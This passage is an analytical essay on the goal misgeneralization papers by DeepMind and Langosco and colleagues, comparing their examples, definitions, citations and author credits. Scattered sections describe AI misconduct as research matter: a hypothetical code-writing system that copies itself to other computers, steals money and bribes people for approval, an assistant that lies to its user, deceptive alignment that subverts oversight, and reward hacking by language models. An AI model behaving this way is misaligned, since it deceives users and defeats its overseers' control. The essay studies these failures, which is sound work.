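$$\text{score} = w_c \cdot \text{cost} + w_s \cdot \text{stops} + w_n \cdot \text{night}.$$

One set of weights is $(-1, -5, -3)$, which counts all three features against a flight, as most travelers would. The other is $(1, -5, 2)$, which also penalizes stops but rewards flights that are expensive or leave at night. Both sets satisfy the same four constraints from training, but they lead to opposite choices of flight at test.

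The hypothetical flights in the table show how this can happen. A flight written as $(3, 0, 1)$ costs 300 dollars, has no stops and flies at night. Each row is one training example, in which the customer prefers the first flight to the second. The system has to score the preferred flight higher, which constrains the weights.

| Preferred | Rejected | Constraint | $(-1, -5, -3)$ | $(1, -5, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
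| $(3, 0, 0)$ | $(3, 1, 0)$ | $w_s < 0$ | $-5 < 0$ | $-5 < 0$ |
| $(4, 0, 0)$ | $(3, 1, 0)$ | $w_c > w_s$ | $-1 > -5$ | $1 > -5$ |
| $(2, 0, 1)$ | $(2, 1, 0)$ | $w_n > w_s$ | $-3 > -5$ | $2 > -5$ |
| $(2, 1, 0)$ | $(3, 2, 1)$ | $w_c + w_s + w_n < 0$ | $-9 < 0$ | $-2 < 0$ |

Both sets of weights meet all four constraints, so the training data gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Suppose a customer is choosing between two nonstop flights, a day flight for 300 dollars and a night flight for 600. Under the first set, the day flight scores $-3$ and the night flight scores $-6 - 3 = -9$, so a system using those weights books the day flight. Under the second set, the day flight scores $3$ and the night flight scores $6 + 2 = 8$, so the system books the night flight at twice the price.

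The preferred flight in every training example had fewer stops, and both sets weight stops heavily enough to decide the choice. The second set's odd weights on price and departure time had no effect until two flights had the same number of stops. The customer's answer to the test question would add a fifth constraint, $3w_c + w_n < 0$, which the first set meets, with $-6$, and the second does not, with $5$. One more example is therefore enough to exclude the second set, and the system needs no new skill to do better, since it already uses all three features. In a real system with many more features, the difficulty is knowing which example to add.

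### Shields and trees

Two of the five main examples involve agents in simple grids. In Monster Gridworld, the agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. If a monster catches an agent that has a shield, the agent loses no points, and the encounter destroys both the monster and the shield.

The team trained the agent in 25-step episodes and tested it in 200-step episodes. Shields are very useful early in an episode, while monsters are still around. Once the monsters are gone, shields are useless, but each apple is still worth a point. On the paper's companion website, Shah and colleagues report that the agent never switched completely to apples and kept collecting a large number of useless shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes collected apples almost exclusively after the monsters were gone.

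Monster Gridworld closely resembles Barnett's Keys and Chests, but the cause of the change is different. Barnett proposed altering the mix of objects, whereas the Monster Gridworld agent itself removes the reason for collecting shields by destroying the monsters. The designers changed only the length of the episodes.

The website labels its videos of this agent "cherry-picked" and links to randomly selected videos beside them, so readers can check how typical the behavior is.

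In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by chopping trees and learns continually in a single run that never resets, so there is no separate test phase. New trees grow more slowly when few are left, so the best policy is to chop at a sustainable rate. While the agent was still bad at chopping, there were always plenty of trees, and "chop as fast as possible" was a good goal. When it became skilled, it drove the trees extinct.

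The trees eventually came back, and the agent recovered. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the team's Alignment Forum post about the paper, explains that a slight change to the environment would have made the loss permanent. The post uses the example to answer people who think a system would be safe from this failure if it never stopped learning. Whenever a system acts, all its earlier experience can count as training and the present moment as the test. A single bad action might also end the learning, for example if the system copies itself to a server where no one can train it. The team credits the basic point to "Evan", presumably Evan Hubinger.

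### "What's 6?"

The third example uses Gopher, a large language model built by DeepMind, with no further training, only a prompt containing ten worked examples. In each one, the model has to evaluate an expression such as $x + y - 3$ and asks the user for the values of the two unknowns before answering.

The team then gave Gopher expressions with zero, one or three unknowns. In DeepMind's blog post on the paper, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) report that Gopher did well with one and three. It had therefore learned more than a fixed routine of asking two questions. But when there were no unknowns, it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

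"Ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask for whatever is unknown, and at least one thing" lead to the same questions in all ten examples. The case therefore illustrates the definition well and shows that a model can acquire the wrong goal from a prompt. It is less convincing as a case of a model pursuing something. The user only has to send one pointless reply, and "always ask first" sounds as much like a habit as a goal, which the definition does not distinguish.

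Language models have since shown the failure in more consequential forms. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to pursue the answer's position, even on kinds of data they had never trained on. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment that is closer to the Gopher case, because the bias was only in the prompt. When the correct answer in all the worked examples was A, models argued for A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of data makes a language model behave badly in general. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also places this phenomenon in the same line of research as the two 2022 papers.

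### The expert and the anti-expert

The fourth example comes from earlier DeepMind research on cultural transmission, or how agents learn from one another. An agent moves around a simulated 3D world containing several colored spheres. It gets a reward for visiting them in the correct order, which changes at random, and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, though it sometimes drops out partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and did about as well as it.

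The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it too and, according to Shah and colleagues, did far worse than an agent that acts at random.

The agent's observations include its rewards, so it could in principle have responded to the string of penalties by no longer following the bot. Hubinger's 2019 proposals included a test with falsified reward readings. In this experiment the readings were accurate, and the agent still kept to its proxy. Following the bot had always been correct in training, so the agent had little incentive to learn to check that behavior against its rewards.

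This is the most persuasive of the five examples. The agent's behavior at test is skilled, purposeful and clearly contrary to the reward, and nobody designed the environment to produce it. The website's videos of it are also randomly chosen. It is less certain that the agent meets the first condition of the definition. It had some practice without the expert, which sometimes dropped out, but finding the right order is harder while a partner leads the wrong way.

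### InstructGPT as a possible case

The fifth example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed answers to harmful questions, such as how best to rob a grocery store. One explanation is that its training rewarded helpfulness on harmless questions, and the model stayed helpful when it should have refused.

Shah and colleagues treat InstructGPT's harmful answers only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* likewise calls the case speculative. Shah and colleagues are cautious because, according to the forum post, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so harmful answers might have earned high ratings. In that case, the fault lay in the specification. The DeepMind team asked InstructGPT's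 developers, who guessed that the ratings would have varied a lot between raters.

The team suggests settling the question by asking how the raters would have scored a polite refusal. Suppose half of them would have given a harmful answer 7 points and the other half 1, for an average of 4. If a refusal would have averaged 5, the model misgeneralized, because its answer would have scored lower in training than a refusal. If a refusal would have averaged 3, the model did what it was rewarded for in training, and the failure was specification gaming.

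Nobody had collected those ratings, and *More examples of goal misgeneralization* predicts that such questions will get harder to answer as systems and their training data grow more complicated. This limits the paper's central contrast between correct and incorrect specifications. The two are easy to tell apart in a game with one coin, but when the specification is the combined judgment of many people following ambiguous instructions, there may be no fact about whether it was correct.

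### How hard the examples were to find

A reader of the forum post asked how much coaxing the results had needed. A member of the team replied from memory that the two examples found "in the wild", cultural transmission and InstructGPT, had needed none, but that the gridworld examples had needed a good deal.

For Monster Gridworld, the team knew from the start which failure it was looking for. At first the agent learned to avoid the monsters by running around the grid and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. In another version the agent wandered somewhat aimlessly, perhaps because the apples and shields were so close together that planning a route helped little. The team probably solved this by spreading them farther apart.

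The team originally meant Tree Gridworld to show the same failure as Monster Gridworld, but with continual learning. They could not find an algorithm that worked, and the agent usually failed even to learn to collect shields. After a long time, they removed the shields and kept only the trees. The Gopher example worked immediately. It started from the idea that an AI whose task always required gathering some information might come to value doing so for its own sake.

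Other attempts never made it into the paper. In one, the team suspected that a language model which had learned to summarize news articles might pick up the goal of stating real-world facts, and would invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The team member recalled that the model did sometimes make things up, but the general impression was that "it does weird stuff", with no clear goal.

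These details bear on Hubinger's 2019 worry that a demonstration might only reflect its setup. In two of the five examples, the team had to adjust the environment until the failure appeared clearly, and one of the two examples found by accident may not be an example at all. The paper shows that the failure can happen in quite different systems, but not how often it happens when researchers aren't trying to produce it. In the blog post, Shah and colleagues invite others to study that question and to add cases to a public spreadsheet.

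One reader concluded that systems can misgeneralize competently in odd circumstances but usually don't. The reply was that this was true of the systems of the day, which were not very general or competent, but not of future ones. Another reader thought the examples were failures of capability. This reader argued that the agent that follows the anti-expert lacks the ability to adapt, that the tree-chopping agent succeeds in the end, and that it is awkward to say a language model has goals at all.

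The definition gives a partial answer. An agent that can't adapt on its own may still be capable in the paper's sense if a little tuning would teach it to ignore a bad partner, but a critic could reasonably ask to see the result of that tuning in each case. The objection about the trees is weaker, because the recovery depended on the trees growing back.

### Whether mesa-optimization is a type of goal misgeneralization

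The preprint cites RFLO for the concept of mesa-optimization and calls mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization. RFLO's definition does not support this classification. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer by its internal structure, and a model can have that structure without failing at anything, as is the case for the mesa-optimizers they call robustly aligned.

The description is much more accurate if it refers only to *misaligned* mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues treat these as a special case of something broader, as the 2021 preprint also did. They call the problem a kind of "reward-result gap", a term from Leike and colleagues. In their account, a difference between the base objective and the mesa-objective leads to a difference between the base objective and the goal that the model's behavior suggests. Shah and colleagues may have meant only this, and adding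 the word "misaligned" would have made that clear.

Even with that word, a few of RFLO's cases are hard to classify. One is the robot that cleans only because it wrongly believes cleaning destroys dirt. Its goal is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence, which cleaning doesn't do, so its behavior in training doesn't fit its real goal. Under a definition based on behavior, there is no obvious way to establish that the robot had this goal all along.

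Langosco and colleagues disagree, calling the two "distinct behaviors". Their first reason is that a mesa-optimizer may have exactly the right objective, which refutes the DeepMind paper's wording. They also argue that goal misgeneralization happens only out of distribution. This objection is weaker against the DeepMind team in particular, because that team's forum post allows any moment when a system acts to count as a test. On that reading, a model that behaves well for most of its training and then turns on its operators has misgeneralized, even if the situation looks familiar.

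The two teams therefore differ partly in how they use the words. A model can be an example of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization, both or neither, because the first term describes how a model works and the second describes how it fails. Later writers have not settled on one usage. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats mesa-optimization as a route to a bad goal separate from goal misgeneralization, because a learned optimizer may conceal its objective. It agrees with Langosco and colleagues that the two are distinct, but it also makes misalignment part of the definition of "mesa-optimization", as the DeepMind paper does.

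Whether a paper treats mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization affects how much of the idea readers will trace to RFLO. If it is a type, then RFLO described part of the 2022 papers' subject three years before them. If the two are distinct, RFLO looks more like a description of a related problem. Langosco and colleagues make up for this by separately crediting RFLO for the distinction between the two kinds of failure. The DeepMind paper credits RFLO only with the narrower idea of mesa-optimization.

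### What the reference list includes

Shah and colleagues also use the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment without citing a source. Both come from RFLO, where Hubinger and colleagues chose the words because the inner problem lies entirely within the machine learning system, while the outer problem lies between the system and the people outside it. By 2022 alignment researchers used both terms freely, often in the looser senses that Hubinger had tried to sort out in 2020. The missing citation matters little to readers who already know this, and RFLO is in the reference list, but newcomers would not learn from the paper where the terms came from or that their meaning was disputed.

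The omission of the forum posts is more substantial. The reference list includes none of the 2019 and 2020 posts in which Mikulik separated goals from capabilities, Hubinger and Barnett proposed experiments, and Hubinger defined objective robustness. It does include two other Alignment Forum posts, one by Beth Barnes and one by Paul Christiano, so the team was not avoiding forum posts as such.

The most important posts missing from the paper's citations are those that share its ideas. Mikulik's post is entirely about the paper's basic distinction, Hubinger's behavioral definition of objective robustness is very close to the paper's approach, and Barnett had argued at length that the failure needs no internal search. The paper had no need to cite Hubinger's maze or Barnett's grid of keys and chests as designs, because its experiments used neither.

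The paper's behavioral notion of a goal continues the position Shah took in the comments on Hubinger's maze post in September 2019, before Barnett's posts on the subject, so Shah was not simply adopting other people's views. But readers who rely on the paper's references would not find the discussion in which several people developed that position.

### The blog post and the forum post

DeepMind published its blog post for general readers on 7 October, three days after the preprint. The post's text mentions neither RFLO nor the ICML paper, and the only earlier research it discusses is DeepMind's own work on cultural transmission. Company blog posts seldom include a history of the subject, so these omissions alone are weak evidence of how DeepMind credited earlier work.

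Two passages are nonetheless very close to RFLO. One is the line under the title, which describes the failure as "an AI system's capabilities generalise but its goal doesn't". This is almost RFLO's phrase, with "goal" in place of "objective". Forum writers had by then used versions of the phrase for three years, and it had become a common way to explain the problem.

The other passage compares two possible advanced systems, one that does what its designers intend and one that pursues an undesired goal but is smart enough to know that its designers will penalize it for showing it. Shah and colleagues explain that because the two behave identically in training, rewarding only intended behavior might produce either, and that the second would try to subvert human oversight. This is essentially RFLO's deceptive alignment, though RFLO sets out more of the conditions for it. The blog post cites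 no source for the comparison.

The forum post covers a few points for people who have read the blog post and already follow the subject. Like the blog post, it gives no history, but it credits one idea to someone outside the team with the words "As Evan notes". Regular forum readers would probably have known who Evan was. The blog post gives its general readers, who lacked that background, no pointer to the earlier discussion.

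## How the two teams credited each other

Rohin Shah advised the project that became the ICML paper, proposed the term "goal misgeneralization" that it adopted, and then led the DeepMind paper. As a result, the ICML team cites the DeepMind team for the term, and the DeepMind team cites the ICML team for experiments and a definition.

### A name taken from a forthcoming paper

Langosco and colleagues thank Shah in their acknowledgments for proposing the term "goal misgeneralization", and they credit it to "Shah et al. (2022)" in a first-page footnote and in the related-work section. The June 2022 arXiv version lists that work as "Forthcoming, 2022", with the DeepMind paper's full title and all seven authors in their final order. This was about four months before the paper was public, so the DeepMind project was evidently well under way by then.

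Langosco and colleagues say they dropped "objective robustness" to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. The first concern was probably justified, because "objective" in machine learning usually means the function that training optimizes, so "objective robustness failure" could suggest that this function was at fault. The second implies that the ICML team knew DeepMind was writing about the same failure under another name. The ICML team gave up its own term for one from an unpublished paper even though it had published first, and later papers usually adopt the vocabulary of earlier ones.

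In another footnote in the arXiv text, the team explains that the new term emphasizes the connection to out-of-distribution generalization and does not depend on any notion of optimization. The team cites a 2021 talk by Shah, hosted by the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, and so gives him some credit for how it thought about the problem as well as for the name.

Shah and colleagues do not explain where the name came from. In their conclusion they write of failures "that we call *goal misgeneralization*", and they use the same term when describing the ICML team's definition. Someone who read only the DeepMind paper would see an earlier paper with "goal misgeneralization" in its title among the references, and might well assume that the ICML team had coined the term.

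### What the DeepMind team credited and what it claimed

In their introduction, Shah and colleagues cite RFLO and the ICML paper together as "recent work" on how a learning system can coherently pursue an unintended goal even if its specification is correct. This is the central idea of their own paper, so the credit is substantial. Their related-work section, by contrast, mentions RFLO only for mesa-optimization.

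The related-work section credits the ICML team with demonstrating the failure in three reinforcement learning environments: CoinRun, Maze, and Keys and Chests. Shah and colleagues describe their own paper as complementing that work. They do not claim the first demonstration. They list four contributions:

- a definition that needs neither the reinforcement learning framework of the ICML paper nor RFLO's assumptions about a model's internal structure
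- new examples, some designed by hand and some found "in the wild"
- the first application of the idea to shifts that an agent causes by its own behavior, and to language models that learn from a few examples in a prompt without reinforcement learning
- hypothetical stories of how the failure could lead to catastrophe

The claim about shifts that an agent causes itself is consistent with the ICML paper. Langosco and colleagues note in one sentence that an agent's training distribution changes with its policy, but they ran no experiments on this. In all four of their games, the researchers changed the environment themselves, whereas in DeepMind's gridworlds the agents changed it.

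The stories go further than the ICML paper, which argues only in general terms that a capable agent with a wrong goal can do great damage. In the longest story, a company trains an AI system to write software changes, using programmers' judgments of which change is better. The system learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button that accepts a change. For a long time, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Once the system understands its situation well enough, it copies itself to other computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

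Another story involves a more ordinary system, an AI assistant that schedules Alice's social life. It is trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually meets friends in restaurants, so it learns to book restaurants instead of whatever she prefers. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The story extends the coin example to a feature that nobody would think to vary, since there was no pandemic at any point in training.

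The two definitions differ in what they need as input. The ICML team's needs an environment and a reward. The DeepMind team starts from any function $f_\theta$ with adjustable settings $\theta$, and a score $s$ that measures how well it does on some data. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings do about equally well in training but one does much worse in the test:

$$s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{train}}) \approx s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{train}}), \qquad s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{test}}) \gg s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{test}}).$$

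This applies equally to a game-playing agent, a prompted language model and a program that books flights. Shah and colleagues then add conditions about capabilities and goals that the result must meet to count as *goal* misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues argue that their definition identifies the worrying cases more precisely because it requires the model to be capable of the intended goal. It excludes an agent that runs past a coin on a ledge it never learned to reach, whereas the ICML team's definition might not. But the ICML definition has the advantage that researchers can calculate whether a policy meets it, at least on a small grid. Shah and colleagues call their own account of capability provisional.

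The DeepMind team's sphere experiment also gives direct evidence for the ICML team's argument that a competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Both teams illustrated incompetent failure by distorting what the agent sees. Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the CoinRun images in their conference slides, while Shah and colleagues turned the image upside down for the agent that follows a partner between colored spheres, which then got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random in the sphere world usually scores 0 or 1, whereas one that follows the anti-expert gets a significantly negative score. CoinRun could not show this difference, because an agent that dies in a pit and an agent that skillfully runs past the coin both score zero.

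### CoinRun with a different agent

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in an appendix with a different agent. They trained it with the reinforcement learning algorithm V-MPO, where the ICML team had used PPO, and their network had a memory, which the ICML team's lacked. They used about 100 million training levels, compared with the ICML team's 100,000. They trained with ten random seeds, kept the best-performing version from each run and tested it for 1,000 episodes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin.

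The failure appeared again when the coin was in the middle of the level, which suggests that the original result did not depend on PPO, a lack of memory or too few levels.

The DeepMind team also made the coin invisible. The agent's reward stayed nearly the same, so it was probably collecting coins by running into them. Coins often lay in its way because the team placed each one by dropping it until it landed on something solid. This test is more direct than the ICML team's comparison with a policy that cannot see the coin, because it uses the same agent and changes only whether the coin is visible. The result supports the claim that the agent ignores the coin, at least in DeepMind's version.

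In a further experiment, the team varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level during training. For each agent, it chose a starting point, such as 80% of the way along the level, and placed the coin at random between there and the end, in steps of 10%. Agents trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level, at just three relative positions (80%, 90% and 100%), learned to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

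The ICML team had greatly reduced the failure with a different method, moving the coin in only 2% of training levels but letting it appear anywhere in those levels. DeepMind's result is stronger evidence that the agent had learned to pursue the coin, because most of the test positions were outside the training range.

The result contrasts with the ICML team's maze, where agents kept going to the corner until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region around it. This may be because an agent loses little by following the proxy in the maze, while an agent that jumps over the coin and runs to the end of a CoinRun level gets nothing unless it turns back. But the two experiments also used different algorithms and networks, so the games alone may not explain the contrast.

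Shah and colleagues cite Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun result as support for using more varied training data, but warn that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment.

### Whether the papers were concurrent

The ICML team's experiments were public on 28 May 2021, sixteen months before the DeepMind preprint of 4 October 2022. The conference version appeared at ICML in the week of 17–23 July 2022, about eleven weeks before the preprint.

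The two teams' published experiments were not concurrent. Three of DeepMind's five main examples use systems whose papers came out well after May 2021: Gopher in December 2021, and the cultural transmission agent and InstructGPT in March 2022. DeepMind researchers could have worked with the company's own systems before those papers came out, but the InstructGPT example reproduces an answer printed in OpenAI's paper.

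The ICML team added its formal definition after the 2021 preprint, and by June 2022 it was citing the DeepMind paper as forthcoming. The two teams may well have worked on their definitions during the same months, although neither paper gives dates for this work.

Machine learning conferences commonly excuse authors from comparing their work with papers that appeared only in the few months before the submission deadline. Some count from peer-reviewed publication, and some also consider preprints. If a similar window applied to the date of the DeepMind preprint, the ICML paper would count as concurrent by its conference date, but the 2021 preprint would not. Such rules mainly protect authors who could not reasonably have known about another paper, but Shah had summarized the 2021 experiments in his newsletter while working at DeepMind. His team also did not need the excuse, because it discussed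 the ICML paper at some length and called it "recent" rather than concurrent.

Shah and colleagues cite only the 2022 ICML version of the other team's paper. Citing the published version is normal, but it makes that team's experiments seem to date from the same year as Shah and colleagues' own. The ICML version partly corrects this impression by mentioning an earlier public version that used the term "objective robustness failure".

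The acknowledgments are less balanced than the citations. The ICML team thanks Shah. The DeepMind team thanks six people for their feedback, but none of them is an author of the ICML paper. The DeepMind team also credits one of the six, Ed Hughes, with alerting it to the cultural transmission example. Nothing in either paper suggests that the ICML team advised DeepMind in return, so DeepMind may have had nobody on that team to thank.

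### Who is on which author list

The ICML team's own list of authors changed between 2021 and 2022.

| Version | Authors, in order |
|---|---|
| Preprint, May 2021 | Koch, Langosco, Pfau, Le, Sharkey |
| ICML proceedings, July 2022 | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Krueger |
| ICML talk slides, 2022 | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Orseau, Krueger |

Jack Koch is the first author of the preprint, which marks Koch and Lauro Langosco as equal contributors. Langosco is the first author of the conference version, which marks Langosco, Koch and Lee Sharkey as equal contributors. The team gives no reason for the change in order.

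In the contribution statement of the arXiv version, Langosco and colleagues credit the original idea to Koch and Langosco and the CoinRun test to Sharkey. They write that Sharkey suggested using the Procgen games, and that he, Koch, Langosco and Jacob Pfau set up and trained the CoinRun agent. Langosco and Pfau modified the games, and Langosco ran the experiments that varied the position of the coin and the cheese. Sharkey, with Langosco's help, devised and ran the tests that compared the actor with the critic. This new work is consistent with Sharkey's move from fifth author to third, although the statement does not connect the two.

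Krueger joined after the preprint. He made technical proposals and major contributions to the manuscript, which he wrote with Koch, Langosco and Sharkey.

James Le is an author of the preprint, and Koch, Langosco and colleagues name him as a collaborator in their 2021 forum post about the experiments. He is not an author of the conference paper, and he is not named in its contribution statement or acknowledgments. The team gives no reason for his omission.

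Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher, is listed as an author of the ICML paper on arXiv and in the slides for the conference talk, but not in the proceedings. According to a footnote, he joined after ICML's deadline for adding authors. He tested the formal definition on a grid, following a specification by Langosco and Krueger. Shah and colleagues cite the proceedings version, so their reference omits Orseau, the paper's only author from their own company.

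## Whether the 2021 demonstrations were the first

Both versions of the paper on the 2021 experiments claim to be first, but the wording changed. Koch and colleagues wrote of "the first explicit empirical demonstrations" of objective robustness failures. In the ICML version, Langosco and colleagues dropped the word "explicit", so the claim now implies that no earlier experiment showed the failure, even if nobody pointed it out at the time. Both versions define the failure only for reinforcement learning, so an earlier case would need an agent that learned from rewards and then, in an unfamiliar situation, skillfully pursued something other than what had earned them.

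### Agents that lost their skills

DeepMind researchers had tested agents in changed environments four years earlier. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small environments for studying safety problems. In one of them, an agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. It trains on a single layout, and in the test the bridge over the lava is one square higher or lower. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a quick success scores well above zero. The two algorithms the team tried averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test.

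The agents behaved erratically, for example by running straight at the lava or bumping into the same wall for a whole episode. This is a capability failure, since the goal square had not moved and neither behavior serves any other plausible goal. Such behavior is also expected after training on one layout, where an agent can succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

Agents in some of the other environments misbehaved competently. When the task was to water tomatoes, they learned to put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered. But this earned them a high reward, so the fault was in the reward. Leike and colleagues classify an environment as a specification problem if its reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designers want, and as a robustness problem if the two are identical. The coin agent would count as a robustness problem, along with the agents that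 ran into the lava.

Leike and colleagues also suggest prioritizing specification problems, because any agent has an incentive to become more robust and so gather more reward. That argument fails for an agent that has learned to pursue something other than the reward, which is a good reason to split their robustness category in two.

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (2020) is closer to the 2021 experiments in design. A simulated robot had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys were red or green in training and grey in the test. A robot that did badly with grey keys might have been looking for colored ones or might just have got stuck. The paper compares methods by average reward, which can't show which of these happened.

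### Drivers that copied the brake light

Imitation learning provides a closer parallel. In behavioral cloning, a network learns from recordings to predict an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that such a network can do worse when it has more information. In the paper's example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking well from the light alone. When the network drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, so it never starts to brake.

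They produced the same effect in two standard control tasks and three Atari games by giving the network the previous action. In *Pong*, this network predicted the expert's moves better than one without the previous action, but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

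The cause is much the same as in CoinRun, since the network relied on something that correlated with the right behavior only in training. But a car that keeps repeating its last action has mostly lost the ability to drive, so it is not a competent agent with a different goal. The networks also learned from demonstrations, without rewards. De Haan and colleagues distinguish the true causes of an expert's actions from irrelevant correlates, rather than goals from capabilities.

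Their remedy does resemble the DeepMind paper's later test of capability, which is whether a little tuning would make a model do the intended task. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that worked, using either questions to the expert or the scores from trial episodes. This took far fewer questions than the standard method. That network evidently had the skill already, but they had trained it specially to allow this search, so the result does not show that the original, confused networks had the skill too.

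Researchers still describe this problem in terms of spurious correlations and shortcuts. A recent example is *GABRIL* (2025), which uses gaze data to improve what a network trained by behavior cloning learns from images.

### Experiments that stopped one step short

Two earlier studies had much of what the 2021 demonstrations needed. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, trained agents to find a goal in 3D mazes. In some experiments, the maze and the goal's position never changed, and the agents took nearly the shortest path even from random starting points because they had learned in training where the goal was.

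This is close to the training half of the 2021 maze experiment with the cheese. But Dhiman and colleagues did not then move the goal to see whether the agents still went to the old place. Agents trained with a fixed goal were also tested with a fixed goal. The team trained other agents on up to 1,000 mazes and tested them on 100 unfamiliar ones, and found a limit on capability, with no evidence that the agents could remember where they had found the goal and return to it more efficiently.

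Researchers who built navigation agents probably could have predicted the result of moving the goal. *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the goal of earlier agents as "hardcoded in neural network parameters", so that each new target requires retraining. The paper instead gives the agent a picture of the target as an input. This earlier work supports the 2021 preprint's concession that practitioners may already have known about such failures.

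The other study is *Understanding RL Vision*, the 2020 article on CoinRun whose tools the 2021 team used. Its agent trained for about 2 billion time steps and failed about 1 level in 200. The researchers found a feature in the network that responded to coins and affected the estimated chance of success. At one point the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. It would have been natural to conclude that the agent was trying to reach the coin.

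But the shape was next to a wall, as coins always were in training. When jbkjr and Langosco moved the coin in 2021, the same agent ran past it. So a competent agent with the wrong goal already existed in 2020, and researchers had examined its network in detail, but the failure wasn't visible until this test.

### Shortcuts, underspecification and proxy rewards

Other researchers had described the causes of such failures in general terms. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues wrote about shortcut learning, in which a network relies on features that give the right answer in training but not elsewhere. That same year, D'Amour and colleagues wrote about underspecification, in which the same training process can produce models that score equally well at first but behave differently in use. Underspecification is very close to the first part of the DeepMind definition. Shah and colleagues accordingly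 describe goal misgeneralization as a subproblem of robustness, and list underspecification and spurious correlations among the names for the broader problem.

These accounts explain why a model might fail, but not which of the two kinds of failure will occur. The 2021 preprint makes the same point about robustness research in general.

Singh and colleagues' 2010 paper, on agents that do better when they train on a proxy reward, is less similar to the 2021 experiments. In the 2010 paper, the designer chooses the proxy, and an agent that scores well on the true reward is not an example of goal misgeneralization.

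### Snow, rulers and hospitals

The DeepMind paper's appendix poses a more serious challenge to the claim. In it, Shah and colleagues redescribe four image classifiers from earlier research as cases of goal misgeneralization:

- In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using only pictures of wolves that had snow in them. It labeled any picture with snow a wolf and any other picture a husky.
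- Also in 2016, Wu and Zhang tried to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Critics suggested that the "non-criminals" in the data were smiling and the "criminals" were frowning. Shah and colleagues add that they do not endorse such research.
- Narla and colleagues noted in 2018 that their classifier for skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.
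- Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays predicted it more often for images from hospitals with sicker patients.

If these are cases of goal misgeneralization, researchers had demonstrated it by 2016, five years before the preprint and three years before RFLO.

The wolf classifier is probably the best of the four examples. If someone tested it on 50 huskies in snow and 50 wolves on grass, it would get all 100 wrong, whereas random guessing would get about half right. Such consistent errors show that the classifier is reliably detecting something. Ribeiro and colleagues chose their pictures to produce this bias, but that does not disqualify the example, since the 2021 team also put the cheese in the corner on purpose.

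It is much less clear that the classifiers had the capability that the DeepMind definition requires. Shah and colleagues list the capability of all four only as "image feature detection", and they describe no attempt to tune any of them. A network that detects rulers may have learned nothing about tumors. If so, it lacks the skill for the intended task, and its failure is one of capability by their definition. They write only that one "can interpret" the results as goal misgeneralization, and they leave the classifiers out of their five main examples.

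Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the problem resembles one in supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and they describe both as forms of "competent misgeneralization". But they argue that failures of capability and failures of goals are hard to separate in supervised learning. Their example is adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. These might exploit bugs in the classifier, which would mean it lacks a skill, or they might exploit real patterns in the data that people don't notice, which the classifier is skillfully using although nobody wanted it to.

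They argue that capabilities and goals can be formally distinguished in reinforcement learning, where capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding what earns reward. The environment does have separate rules for what happens next and for how much reward it gives, but the distinction applies less obviously to the coin agent, a network that turns images into actions and may have no separate parts for the two kinds of understanding.

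I think the better argument for limiting the claim to reinforcement learning is the practical one that an agent gives observers more behavior to judge by. The coin agent makes dozens of moves in a level, and most of them take the same skill whether it is heading for the coin or the wall. A classifier gives one label per picture, and that label is the only evidence of both its skill and its goal. This difference depends on how much a system does, and only indirectly on how it learned, so that limit is convenient but somewhat arbitrary.

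### What is left of the claim

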